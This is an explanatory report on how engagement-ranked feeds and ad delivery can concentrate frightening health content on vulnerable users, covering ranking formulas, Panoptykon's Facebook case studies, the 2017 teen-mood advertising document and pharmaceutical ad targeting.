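# Recommender systems that exploit users' fears and vulnerabilities: the documented cases, the audits and the regulators' response

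## How personalisation can come to act on a user's fears

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts a user sees. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix soon followed with one for films. Social media companies adopted the idea late, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Facebook ordered its feed by a hand-written formula in 2010, and Twitter (now X) introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched the same year, was built around its ranked feed.

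Nearly all of these feeds use engagement-based ranking, which orders content by the predicted chance that the user will watch, click, like, comment or share. The predictions depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer or predict someone's traits, interests or behaviour. Companies chose engagement partly because they can measure it for every post, whereas nobody can trace the effect of a single video on whether the user is glad of the app a year later. Engagement also suits their business, because they make most of their money by selling advertisers users' time and clicks.

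Personalisation usually works well. Someone in Princeton who lingers on local videos and food videos will start seeing videos about Princeton restaurants without following any accounts. Problems start when a person reliably reacts to videos related to a lump they found last week or a death in the family.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

X is the easiest system to describe because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the version released in 2025. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers whom the software finds through models of the user's interests and interactions. TikTok's main feed does not draw on the user's friends at all, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Edelson,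 Haugen and McCoy. They add that many safety worries about feeds concern material from outside the user's own circle, which the user never signalled a wish to see.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate post, for example by liking it, replying to it or watching it. As Narayanan describes it, the estimate is based on how similar users responded to similar posts, where "similar" mostly means similar in behaviour. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. A stated age or home town adds little to that. The record can also reveal things the user never disclosed. When Netflix customers complained that film thumbnails seemed to match their race, the company replied that it does not ask for race, but viewing history alone can be enough to infer something close to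 it. An illness or a bad month could plausibly show up just as clearly.

The software then has to turn these predictions into a single number. The usual form is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists X's 2023 weights, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the weight for a reply to 5.0.

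An example with invented probabilities shows how much the weights can matter. A pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, so under the 2023 weights it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. An upsetting post has a 2% chance of a like, 0.5% of a repost and 2% of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.27 = 0.285 and appears higher in the feed. If the reply weight were cut to 5 and the others stayed the same, the pleasant post would rank higher, with a score of 0.12 against 0.115.

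What users see therefore depends a good deal on a few numbers that staff set by hand. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. After the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects this simply moved the reward to posts that start arguments. YouTube instead ranks mainly by how long it expects the user to watch, and TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time.

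In the last stage, re-ranking, the system removes posts that are too old or flagged "unsafe", spaces out posts by the same author or on the same topic, and inserts adverts. X also runs some filters before ranking.

### Why watch time cannot tell interest from distress

People watch or swipe away from videos far more often than they press "like". YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained their system on completed watches rather than thumbs up or down because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches. TikTok takes this furthest by filling the screen with one video and showing the next only when the user swipes, which lets it measure how long the user stayed on each one.

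The system measures how long a user watches. A woman waiting for biopsy results watches to the end, in dread, as a stranger describes the symptoms she has. A medical student watches the same clip to the end out of curiosity. Both leave the same entry in the log used to train the model. A company could look for other signs, such as a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". Where those are missing or carry little weight in the score, the model makes the same prediction that a user will watch, whether the user feels dread or delight.

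Adding the reactions together makes matters worse, because a high probability of one reaction can make up for a low probability of any other, at a fixed rate. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". A video that someone is nearly certain to finish can outrank one they would have liked and thanked the author for. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated the spread of posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. The gap narrowed when they held a post back until the model also predicted some replies or quotations, which they class as thoughtful reactions. That classification seems generous, since many replies are quarrels. Simulated election posts are also very different from health fears, but one reaction can make up for another in the same way in both cases.

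In *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026), Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, borrows an analogy from the Knight-Georgetown Institute. A party guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest wants more and refills it, although the guest has been trying to eat better.

There is some direct evidence that feeds promote posts that hold people's attention even when people would not ask for them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, then compared each person's answers with the posts in two feeds, one from accounts they followed and one chosen by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the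 Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* similarly reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Neither result is about fear or illness.

### A feedback loop in numbers

A recommender chooses what to show based on what the user did before, and what the user does next depends largely on what it showed. Knott, Hannah and colleagues point out in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (2021) that what the system learns therefore depends partly on what it learned earlier.

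An example with invented figures shows how quickly a feed can change. Suppose 5 in every 100 videos in a feed are sad, and one user finishes 40% of the sad videos but only 20% of the others. Out of 100 videos, that user finishes 2 sad ones and 19 others, so 9.5% of the finished videos are sad. If each new feed has the same share of sad videos as the user's finished videos from the last feed, and the user's behaviour stays the same, the odds of a sad video (sad against not sad) double each round: 1 to 19, 2 to 19, 4 to 19 and so on. The table shows this case beside two variations.

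| Feed | Finished twice as often | Finished 1.2 times as often | Twice as often, but a fifth of the feed keeps the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Round 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Round 2 | 17% | 7.0% | 14% |
| Round 3 | 30% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Round 4 | 46% | 9.8% | 28% |

The user's taste stays constant in every column. In the first, a steady two-to-one tendency raises the theme's share of the feed from a twentieth to nearly half. A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that narrows to one theme in this way as the user reacts to it. How far the feed narrows depends heavily on the size of the initial difference and on whether some of the feed is reserved for unrelated material. If the rounds continue with a fifth of the feed fixed, the theme's share levels off at about 63% instead of gradually approaching 100%.

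Real systems have several checks that the first column lacks. The diversity rules in re-ranking work much like the reserved fifth, and platforms demote some borderline material. Users get bored, or upset enough to close the app, and they can also complain. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) noted that Twitter's published formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet".

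Other features have the opposite effect. The toy feed allocates places proportionally, while a real ranker sorts. If the model predicts a 40% chance that the user will finish a sad video and a 20% chance for any other video, sorting on that number alone would fill the top of the next feed with sad videos. The system also draws on the behaviour of similar users, so it needs little evidence from this one. Creators make more of whatever spreads; European political parties complained that Facebook's ranking had forced them to publish far more negative posts. Exploration, which means showing unfamiliar topics to see how the user responds, dilutes a theme that has taken over the feed, but it is also how the system first detects a fear that the user has never searched for.

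A toy model can't show how often this produces a real rabbit hole, partly because predictions about individuals are poor. According to Narayanan, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Knott and colleagues reviewed the outside research up to 2021 and found very mixed results, with some studies reporting significant harmful effects, some small ones and some none.

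### Advertising adds a paying customer

An advertising system also predicts users' reactions, but an advertiser pays for a particular reaction. The advertiser begins with targeting, describing the audience it wants by age, place or interest. Users state some of these interests themselves, but many are inferred interests, labels such as "oncology" that the platform attaches to people because of their behaviour.

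Platforms can also use people's behaviour on other websites and apps. A tracking pixel is code on a website or app that reports a visitor's actions to an advertising platform. If a clinic installs one, the platform may receive a record that a certain browser opened the page on chemotherapy, and it will try to match that browser to an account. The advertiser can then pay to reach the same visitors again. It can also ask for a lookalike audience, which the platform builds by searching for users who resemble those on a list of the advertiser's existing customers. If a betting company's most active customers include people with a gambling problem, the company could find more such people this way without specifying problem gambling as a targeting criterion.

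The platform then runs an auction each time a space opens in someone's feed, comparing the adverts whose audience includes that person. Platforms commonly multiply each bid by the predicted chance that this user will take the action the advertiser is paying for, with some adjustment for quality, so the highest bid does not always win.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the seller of an unproven cancer remedy bids €2 a click and a shoe shop bids €3, and both target every adult in the country. A healthy user has a 0.5% chance of clicking on the remedy and a 1% chance of clicking on the shoes. Showing the remedy is worth 1 cent to the platform and showing the shoes is worth 3 cents, so the user sees the shoes. A frightened user has a 4% chance of clicking on the remedy, which raises its value to 8 cents, so that user sees the remedy. Ad delivery, the platform's choice of which users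 within the target audience see an advertisement, has directed the remedy to frightened people even though the seller did not ask for them.

It is well established that a platform's delivery of job adverts can skew their audience by itself. *Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023), a briefing for European regulators, summarises an experiment in which Ali and colleagues ran job adverts on Facebook with the same target audience, bidding strategy and timing. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. A later study by Ali and colleagues suggests that advertisers and the platform share responsibility for who sees clickbait, scams and other problem adverts. Black participants saw a higher fraction of clickbait only where advertisers had targeted them. Hispanic participants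 saw more deceptive adverts among adverts with essentially no targeting, which points to the platform's delivery.

### Vulnerable groups, vulnerable moments

Vulnerability has two main senses in this field. In one, it belongs to a fixed group, such as children or disabled people, whose members need protection because of who they are. In the other, it is a condition that can come and go. A confident, well-educated adult is easier to frighten in the week after a diagnosis, and easier to sell to. The consumer-research definition that Bol, Strycharz and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability in a tracked society*, adopt has room for both, since it has vulnerability arising from personal characteristics, personal states and outside conditions together. (Statutes draw the line in their own ways.)

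They also borrow a distinction between two ways in which vulnerability can lead to unfair treatment. A person may be unable to judge the information, perhaps because of age or schooling, or may understand it but give in to pressure because of fear, low self-esteem or money trouble. Better labelling might help people who cannot follow how targeted advertising works, but it seems unlikely to do much for those who know why they are seeing an advert and are still frightened by it.

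Temporary vulnerabilities are harder for a personalised system to handle than lasting ones such as age. A platform can ask for a date of birth, but users don't formally report that they are grieving. Their behaviour still changes, and the models use that behaviour to personalise content. Bol and colleagues combined tracking data with a survey to see which Facebook users encountered which companies' posts. Health-related posts went more to older people, women, those who trusted online companies and those in poorer health. This is an association, and it is unclear how far advertisers, the platform or the users' own choices produced it. As the researchers acknowledge, the pattern is not sinister in itself, since people with a health condition may be glad to hear about something that helps.

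Exploitation can be deliberate, as when an advertiser picks a label because it identifies anxious people, or a company scores its customers to find the ones who cannot stop. It can also be a by-product of optimisation, as in the toy feed, where nobody used the word "sad" in any label or rule. Szymielewicz and Głowacka hypothesise that behavioural patterns may reveal addictions, eating disorders or anxiety, and that a system that maximises engagement ends up exploiting them. They acknowledge that researchers have lacked the platform data to verify cause.

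The by-product account fits what outsiders know of the engineering. Social media companies employ plenty of psychologists, but according to Narayanan the ranking algorithms contain little human insight into what hooks people and mostly find patterns in behavioural records. His example is adverts showing earwax or toenail fungus. Probably nobody set out to disgust millions of readers. Clicks on adverts are so rare that an advert counts as a success if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the people it repelled are not counted.

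But an unintended effect stops being innocent once people notice it. Advertisers learned that disgusting pictures work and started using them on purpose. Facebook had users rate posts as "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and found that posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad. A model that demoted the bad posts worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. Perhaps no one at Facebook intended the original effect, but by early 2021 the company had measured it and rejected the stronger correction. Intent also affects the remedy. A regulator can forbid advertisers to select people by illness, but if a ranking system finds ill people without being told to, its objective has to change, or at least someone has to keep measuring its effects.

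### How outsiders test these systems

Researchers outside the companies can run a sock-puppet audit, in which they create fake accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform recommends. In a data donation, a form of crowd-sourced audit, real users give researchers their own platform records. A scrape collects public pages or posts in bulk. In a carrier-puppet audit, researchers put something that reaches real people, such as a paid advertisement, into the live system and track where it goes. Companies themselves run randomised experiments, showing different versions of a feed to different groups of users. These experiments are the most reliable way to establish cause, but outsiders can seldom run them.

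In a code audit, researchers read the system's source code. This is the rarest of these methods. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code, and that study did not concern a recommender system. In their own audit of X's published code, they could not trace the code further at 13 points because it relied on a model, a list or a setting that the company had withheld. X has since released more, including the parameters that weight each signal, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

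## Health anxiety on Facebook: the two Panoptykon studies

In 2021 a young Polish mother complained that Facebook kept showing her seriously ill people. One of her parents had died of cancer, and becoming a mother had made health an even more sensitive subject. Her feed was full of adverts about cancer, genetic disorders and other severe conditions, including appeals to pay for the treatment of children and young adults. The Panoptykon Foundation calls her Joanna to protect her privacy. Together with Piotr Sapieżyński, a research scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, it recorded what Facebook showed her in 2021 and again in 2023. Both times it also tested whether Facebook's settings could remove the material.

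Both studies combine data donation with a small experiment, since Joanna changed her settings or behaviour partway through. A sock-puppet test would have been easier to repeat, but an invented account would have lacked her years of activity, which the system was presumably responding to.

### The adverts of 2021

Panoptykon Foundation's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021) covers more than 2,000 adverts in Joanna's feed over two months. About one in five concerned health, and many of those showed terminally ill children or mentioned fertility problems. Facebook had also attached 21 inferred health-related interests to her account, including "oncology", "cancer awareness", "genetic disorder", "neoplasm" (a tumour) and "spinal muscular atrophy" (an inherited disease that wastes the muscles).

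Panoptykon thought Facebook had most likely inferred these labels from Joanna's activity on Facebook and elsewhere online. According to the technology site BGR, journalists at The Markup asked Facebook about health interests in general. The company's spokesman Tom Channick said they came from activity on Facebook itself, such as the pages people like and the adverts they click on, and that the company did not use medical history. Even if so, when an anxious user clicks on a leukaemia advert to check the symptoms, Facebook could give her a label that leads it to show her more such adverts.

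Joanna used her right of access under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask Facebook which personal data it had used to deliver particular adverts to her, and which data the health labels were based on. By October 2021 she had received no meaningful answer, so she could not know which of her habits to change.

Facebook let users disable individual interests and ask to see fewer adverts on certain topics, and Joanna did both. The fullest figures are in Sapieżyński's slides, *Individual and Societal Effects of Ad Delivery Algorithms*. At the start, 38% of Joanna's adverts concerned parenting, adult health or infant health. The share was 22% a week after she disabled all the relevant interests, and 35% a month after.

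The 38% is higher than "one in five" because it includes parenting, and there is nothing odd about a toddler's mother seeing adverts for parents. What matters is the fall and the recovery. Two thousand adverts in two months is roughly 230 a week. If each percentage comes from about a week of adverts, chance alone could move it by some six points either way. The drop to 22% and the climb back are both too large for that, while the gap between 38% and 35% could easily be noise. (This treats every advert as an independent draw. A single charity running a big campaign for a fortnight could move the figures further.)

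After Joanna disabled the health interests, adverts whose buyers had selected those interests disappeared, but Facebook then inferred new interests in "Intensive Care Unit", "Preventative Healthcare" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". When she asked to see fewer adverts about parenting, they became rarer at first and then returned, and "Parenting" and "Childcare" appeared as new interests that advertisers could use. According to Panoptykon, none of the changes seemed to affect how often she saw the adverts that troubled her most, those about prenatal and infant health.

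So disabling a label removed it but not whatever had produced it. Someone who had just rejected "oncology" would probably not want "Intensive Care Unit" instead. A user in Joanna's position would have had to keep returning to the settings to delete new interests, and to guess which ones mattered.

### The leukaemia appeal

New labels may not be the main reason the adverts came back. One advert in Sapieżyński's slides is an appeal for Adam, who has leukaemia. Facebook's "Why you're seeing this ad" panel at first listed Joanna's gender, her location in Poland and her interests in "Neoplasm" and "Leukemia". The slides show the same appeal again after she had disabled the interests, with only her gender and location listed in the panel.

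The most likely explanation is that the advertiser targeted women in Poland and Facebook's ad delivery system chose Joanna from among them because it predicted that she would respond. Panoptykon interprets the experiment as a whole in the same way, with the settings restricting what advertisers can select but leaving the platform's own profiling and delivery unchanged. But the campaign may also have been large enough to reach much of Poland's female population, in which case it would have reached Joanna whatever Facebook knew about her. Comparing her feed with that of another Polish woman of her age who had no history of reacting to content about illness would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

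If the delivery explanation is right, a ban on illness labels would not have protected Joanna. Sapieżyński draws this conclusion from her case and his other experiments on ad delivery, and warns that restricting the targeting criteria does not guarantee safer outcomes. Advertisers also need labels less than they used to. *Bad Ads* (Riley, 2025), a report for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, describes Advantage+, a newer product from Facebook's parent company, Meta, that finds a campaign's audience for the advertiser, using sources such as tracking pixels.

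Nothing suggests that the people raising money for Adam wanted to frighten anyone. Another user might have been glad to see the appeal and donate. Riley makes the same point with a woman who kept seeing adverts for prams and other baby products after a miscarriage. She repeatedly searched Google for "miscarriage" in the hope that Facebook would notice. The adverts themselves were ordinary, so a moderator checking them one by one would have had no reason to remove any.

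*Algorithmic Self-Diagnosis from Targeted Ads* (Schoenebeck, Goray and Gunal, 2025) examines how targeted adverts can lead people to diagnose themselves. Joanna's study did not look at this, but someone who already fears cancer could plausibly conclude from repeated cancer adverts that Facebook has detected signs of the disease.

### The suggested posts of 2023

After the first study, Joanna noticed that the themes she had tried to remove from her adverts appeared more often in "suggested for you" posts, which Facebook's recommender system adds to the feed. No advertiser pays for these posts or chooses who sees them, so ad targeting cannot explain them.

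Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* ("Are you worried about your health?", 2023) reports on a second recording, made in June and July 2023. By then, Panoptykon described Joanna as struggling with a health-related anxiety disorder. In just under two months, Facebook showed her more than 2,500 suggested posts. Of these, 1,416 (over 56%) were on themes she had named as toxic for her, an average of 27 a day.

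Many of the posts read like tabloid headlines. One was about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be a symptom of inoperable lung cancer. Another asked readers whether their armpits itched and warned that one possible cause was exceptionally dangerous. A third described pain that might signal an aneurysm as a ticking bomb. Others reported sudden deaths, such as that of a young man who collapsed on a pavement. Several posts linked a common sensation to a fatal disease, which is especially likely to distress a person with health anxiety. They also left out the key fact, so readers had to click to learn it.

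Joanna then spent a week clicking Facebook's "I don't want to see this" button on every post about illness or death. At her average rate, that would have meant around 190 clicks. She said that after she stopped, she kept opening Facebook in the hope that her feedback had reduced the number of such posts, but that it had not. Sometimes she saw a dozen or more posts in a week about the same strange accident, murder or death.

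Riley reports that the number of unwanted posts fell in the first few days and later rose above its level before the clicking began. The adverts had followed a similar pattern two years earlier, decreasing briefly and then returning, although the two experiments tested different buttons on different parts of the feed.

### Why the button might fail

According to Sapieżyński, the system compares users with one another. Joanna had told Facebook that she was not interested in a topic, but her past activity still resembled that of people who had engaged with such posts. He says the algorithm treats engagement as a sign that a user wants the content, so it shows Joanna more. Panoptykon adds that clicking "I don't want to see this" is itself a form of engagement.

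These are separate claims, and the study tested neither. The argument from similar users fits what outsiders know about recommender systems. It would also explain the timing if a burst of negative feedback affected recommendations for a few days before years of earlier behaviour outweighed it. The idea that Facebook rewards posts for being rejected is more doubtful. A platform can easily give such clicks a negative weight, as Twitter did. The posts also became rarer in Joanna's feed at first, which is hard to explain if the system simply counted her clicks in their favour. A weaker version seems more plausible. Joanna had to stop at a post and open a menu to reject it, and if Facebook measured the pause, it would have recorded some interest along with the rejection.

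Another possible explanation does not depend on engagement. Joanna was rejecting a theme, but the software may have applied her choices only to a particular page or kind of post. A murder, a traffic accident and an article about itching are related for someone afraid of death, but a system that sorts posts by publisher or wording might not group them together. If several news pages carried the same story, hiding one page's version would not necessarily affect the others, which is consistent with her complaint about seeing one death again and again.

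The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If old behaviour outweighs new instructions, Facebook could give the instructions more weight or make them last longer. If the software does not recognise the theme, more weight would achieve little, and Facebook would need a better way for users to say what they want to avoid. Meta could find out by examining its logs for Joanna's account, but outsiders can only observe the feed.

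### How much one user can show

The studies provide their strongest evidence on the question they tested directly, whether Facebook's settings reduce the material they are supposed to reduce. Joanna used the settings far more diligently than most people would, but about a month later she was still seeing about as much of the material or more. One clear failure is enough to refute the idea that anyone who dislikes their feed can simply adjust it. The same failure occurred in two parts of Facebook, in two different years, though always with the same person.

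The studies are weaker evidence about cause because neither experiment had a control account, meaning a similar account whose owner left the settings alone. If Polish news pages published far more about deaths in July 2023 than in June, everyone's suggested posts would have become grimmer, and Joanna's clicks might have kept hers from getting even worse. The before-and-after figures cannot rule this out, so the higher count does not show that pressing the button made her feed worse. For Joanna the distinction hardly matters, since the button did not give her what she asked for.

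The lack of a comparison also means that the 56% can't establish amplification, which is a higher share than in some stated baseline. The figure is startling and describes what Joanna saw, but tabloids publish a great deal about death and disease, and nobody knows what share of an ordinary Polish user's suggested posts in those weeks concerned the same themes. If it was 10%, Facebook was concentrating this material on Joanna, but if it was 50%, Facebook was showing it to nearly everybody, which would be a different and arguably bigger problem.

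Joanna chose the themes herself, which is a strength because a researcher would probably not have guessed that a headline about armpits would upset her more than one about war. But the count depends on what she chose to include. Her category covered accidents and murders as well as symptoms, so the 1,416 posts include much more than health content.

The study does not show how common such feeds are, because Panoptykon chose Joanna after she had complained. Panoptykon nevertheless wrote in 2021 that "users are unable to get rid of disturbing content", generalising from one user to all users. It published the study while EU lawmakers were negotiating the DSA, and used it to argue for limits on algorithmic predictions in adverts and recommendations. This campaigning does not make the recorded numbers less reliable, but it is a reason to assess them separately from Panoptykon's campaign claims.

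Others have told similar stories. Mad in America's *Your ‘For You’ Page is Analyzing Your ‘Data Double,’ Tailoring Diagnostic Advertisements* describes how Gaeta, a disabled scholar, spent three months in 2022 studying the health adverts in their own Instagram feed. Cases like this make it unlikely that Joanna's was a one-off, but they also come from people who had a reason to look. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need feeds from users chosen without regard to whether they had noticed it.

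The studies also did not measure harm. Joanna told the Financial Times that she would not say Facebook had caused her anxiety, but that she felt it was exploiting the anxiety and making it worse. Her account is believable, and she is the best witness to her own experience, but she is one person, and there is no record of her symptoms to compare with the record of her feed. Panoptykon quotes the therapist Joanna Flis, who cites research from the University of Arkansas linking five hours a day on social media to a higher risk of anxiety disorders. That research concerns time spent on social media, so it offers little evidence on whether these particular posts did damage.

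The 21 labels prove that Facebook's systems had linked Joanna to serious diseases, but not that the software represented her as afraid. An oncology nurse could have received the same labels. The results fit the claim that Facebook uses its knowledge of people's fears, but they would fit just as well if the exploitation were a by-product of optimisation.

### Meta's reply and the missing repeat

The Financial Times covered the first study in September 2021. Northeastern University's notice of the article, *Time to turn off Facebook’s digital fire hose*, shows that it dealt with a single user who had a history of health anxiety. According to a Facebook spokesperson's reply to the newspaper, quoted by Riley, the company tells people that "removing interests or hiding topics will not stop every related ad", so it offers a range of ways to improve their experience of adverts.

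This is a fair answer to someone who expected the adverts to stop altogether, but it does not explain why Joanna's adverts became much rarer and then returned almost to their old level within a month. It also does not mention the new labels. In effect, the spokesperson conceded the study's main point, that the settings give only partial control, and disagreed about whether users had reason to expect more.

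Panoptykon's announcement of the second study includes no response from Meta, and Riley reports the company's reply only to the first. That leaves the more troubling result, on unpaid posts, without a public explanation from Meta, the only party able to check it. Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Panoptykon's president, said in the announcement that the law did not oblige platforms to offer such buttons, but that any they did offer should work. The European Commission has since made a similar finding about TikTok's "not interested" button.

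Panoptykon also promised to repeat the test to see whether anything had changed after 25 August 2023, when the DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. The original recording ended shortly before that date. Panoptykon's English-language publications from the following months include no results from a repeat test. The studies therefore describe Facebook before those duties applied, and the same buttons may work differently now.

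In October 2026, Meta added a new kind of control to Facebook, called "Your Algorithm". Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, describes it as a set of AI-powered controls for the main feed and for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Users can add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*.

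In principle this could help with one of Joanna's difficulties, because she could have described the unwanted theme in a sentence instead of rejecting it post by post. Whether the benefit would have lasted depends on how much weight Facebook gives a typed request once the user lingers on frightening posts again. A test of the feature would need to record for at least a month. In 2021, disabling interests had cut the share of parenting and health adverts by about two-fifths after one week, so researchers who stopped then might reasonably have concluded that the setting worked.

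## Advertising aimed at illness, mood and other inferred weaknesses

### The 2017 document on young people's moods

Nobody seems to have set out to frighten Joanna, but four years before her complaint, staff at Facebook's Australian office had written a 23-page document that presented young people's low moments as an opportunity for advertisers. The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) described the document, which was marked "Confidential: Internal Only". The staff wrote that Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and interactions in real time to work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or like a "failure". Advertisers could then reach them at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". A presentation for one of Australia's four biggest banks put the number of young users in Australia and New Zealand at 6.4 million, including 1.9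 million high-school pupils with an average age of 16.

The document also described a weekly rhythm, in which Monday to Thursday was for building confidence and the weekend for "broadcasting achievements". Other moments on offer involved body confidence and losing weight.

Facebook first apologised and opened an investigation. In the words the newspaper quoted, Facebook conceded only that staff had bypassed its review process for sensitive research, although the newspaper reported this as an admission that it was wrong to target young children. Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) then called the story's premise misleading. The company said it offered no tools to target people by emotional state. It acknowledged sharing the research with an advertiser, but said the data were anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used the analysis to target adverts.

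The document and Facebook's denial could both be accurate. A bank that learns that teenagers feel least sure of themselves early in the week can book adverts for Monday evening and select users by age, without a list of sad teenagers or a special tool. The denial also concerned what advertisers could select, not whether Facebook's own delivery system responded to mood.

The public evidence about the document is limited. Dixit's *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* and RNZ's *What’s on your mind?* (2017) both relied on The Australian's copy. The Australian did not identify any advert that had used the mood data.

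### What Sarah Wynn-Williams alleged

In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had in fact sold advertisers access to teenagers based on their moods. The transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China* records her saying that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and passed this on to advertisers. She said that a 13-year-old girl deleting a selfie was treated as a good time to sell her a beauty product.

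Wynn-Williams (2025) said in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that "emotional targeting" was widespread throughout her years at Facebook and drew on deleted posts, private conversations and information from data brokers. She cited a patent application for inferring traits such as emotional stability from users' messages, and Facebook marketing research from 2016 on how brands could "tap into emotions".

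These documents are weaker evidence for her claims than her own testimony. Companies patent many things they never build, and advice on making emotional adverts is common in marketing. Her account deserves weight because she was a senior insider, but she worked in policy, and she did not name an advertiser that used the deleted-selfie signal in either her testimony or her written answers.

Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted an internal Facebook exchange in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Grassley, 2025). Staff were discussing how to answer The Australian. Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether it was true that "we can't confirm that we don't target on the basis of insecurity". Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

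Sherman may have meant that Facebook did target insecure people, or that its systems used so many behavioural signals that nobody could be sure none of them tracked insecurity. The second reading fits better with how ad delivery works. Either way, staff had more doubts than the company's public statement suggested.

Meta has kept referring to its 2017 statement, according to Senator Grassley. In July 2025 it sent his staff some research that was already public and a policy on new targeting categories that it had adopted after The Australian's story. By September it had not questioned the accuracy of the messages, according to his office's *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025). The three senators had by then obtained slides from a 2014 Facebook study of the emotions that led 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 to share brands' posts. They said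 the study appeared to contradict the 2017 denial, which seems a stretch because it was a survey, not a targeting tool.

Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote in March that Meta had still not answered in full. Wynn-Williams sued the company in June (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026).

In 2021 Facebook stopped letting advertisers target under-18s by inferred interest. But it never promised to stop gathering the data it used to infer those interests, as the Tech Transparency Project points out in *Broken Promises*.

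### How drug companies found patients

The evidence on illness is better, because Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" feature shows some of the criteria an advertiser chose. The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, collected this information through its Citizen Browser project. According to its article *How We Built a Facebook Inspector*, it paid more than 1,000 Americans to install an application that opened their Facebook accounts one to three times a day and saved the adverts and public posts.

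About 95% of the people The Markup approached did not complete registration, and the application required a desktop or laptop computer. The resulting panel was older and better educated than the country's population. The panel's data can show that a practice exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

The Markup's *How Big Pharma Finds Sick Users on Facebook* found dozens of prescription drug adverts targeted using interests as stand-ins for illness. Facebook offered "cancer awareness" as an interest, for example, though it had no category called "has ovarian cancer".

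| Drug | Main use described | Interests the advertiser selected |
|---|---|---|
| Zejula | Advanced ovarian cancer | "Cancer awareness" |
| Latuda | Bipolar depression | Depression and Bipolar Support Alliance; therapy |
| Anoro | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Cigarettes; "oxygen" |
| Nurtec | Migraine | "International classification of headache disorders" |
| Syprine | Wilson's disease, a rare genetic condition | "Genetic disorder" |
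| Keytruda | Cancer | Bourbon; Corona beer; the chemical industry |

These interests vary widely in how much they reveal. Facebook estimated that nearly 203 million users had an interest in cancer awareness, and most of them can't have been cancer patients. Only about 250,000 had an interest in the Depression and Bipolar Support Alliance, a patients' charity, so that label probably identified ill people and their families much more precisely. An inaccurate label can still be worth buying. If it doubles the share of patients among an advert's viewers, the advertiser wastes less money, even when nine in ten viewers are healthy.

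The Markup's *Facebook Says It’s Dropped “Sensitive” Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) describes a similar panel of more than 600 people in Germany, which The Markup studied with the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. A representative of ClinLife, which recruits patients for clinical trials, told the newspaper that the company's strategy assumed that people with an inferred interest in a disease had the disease.

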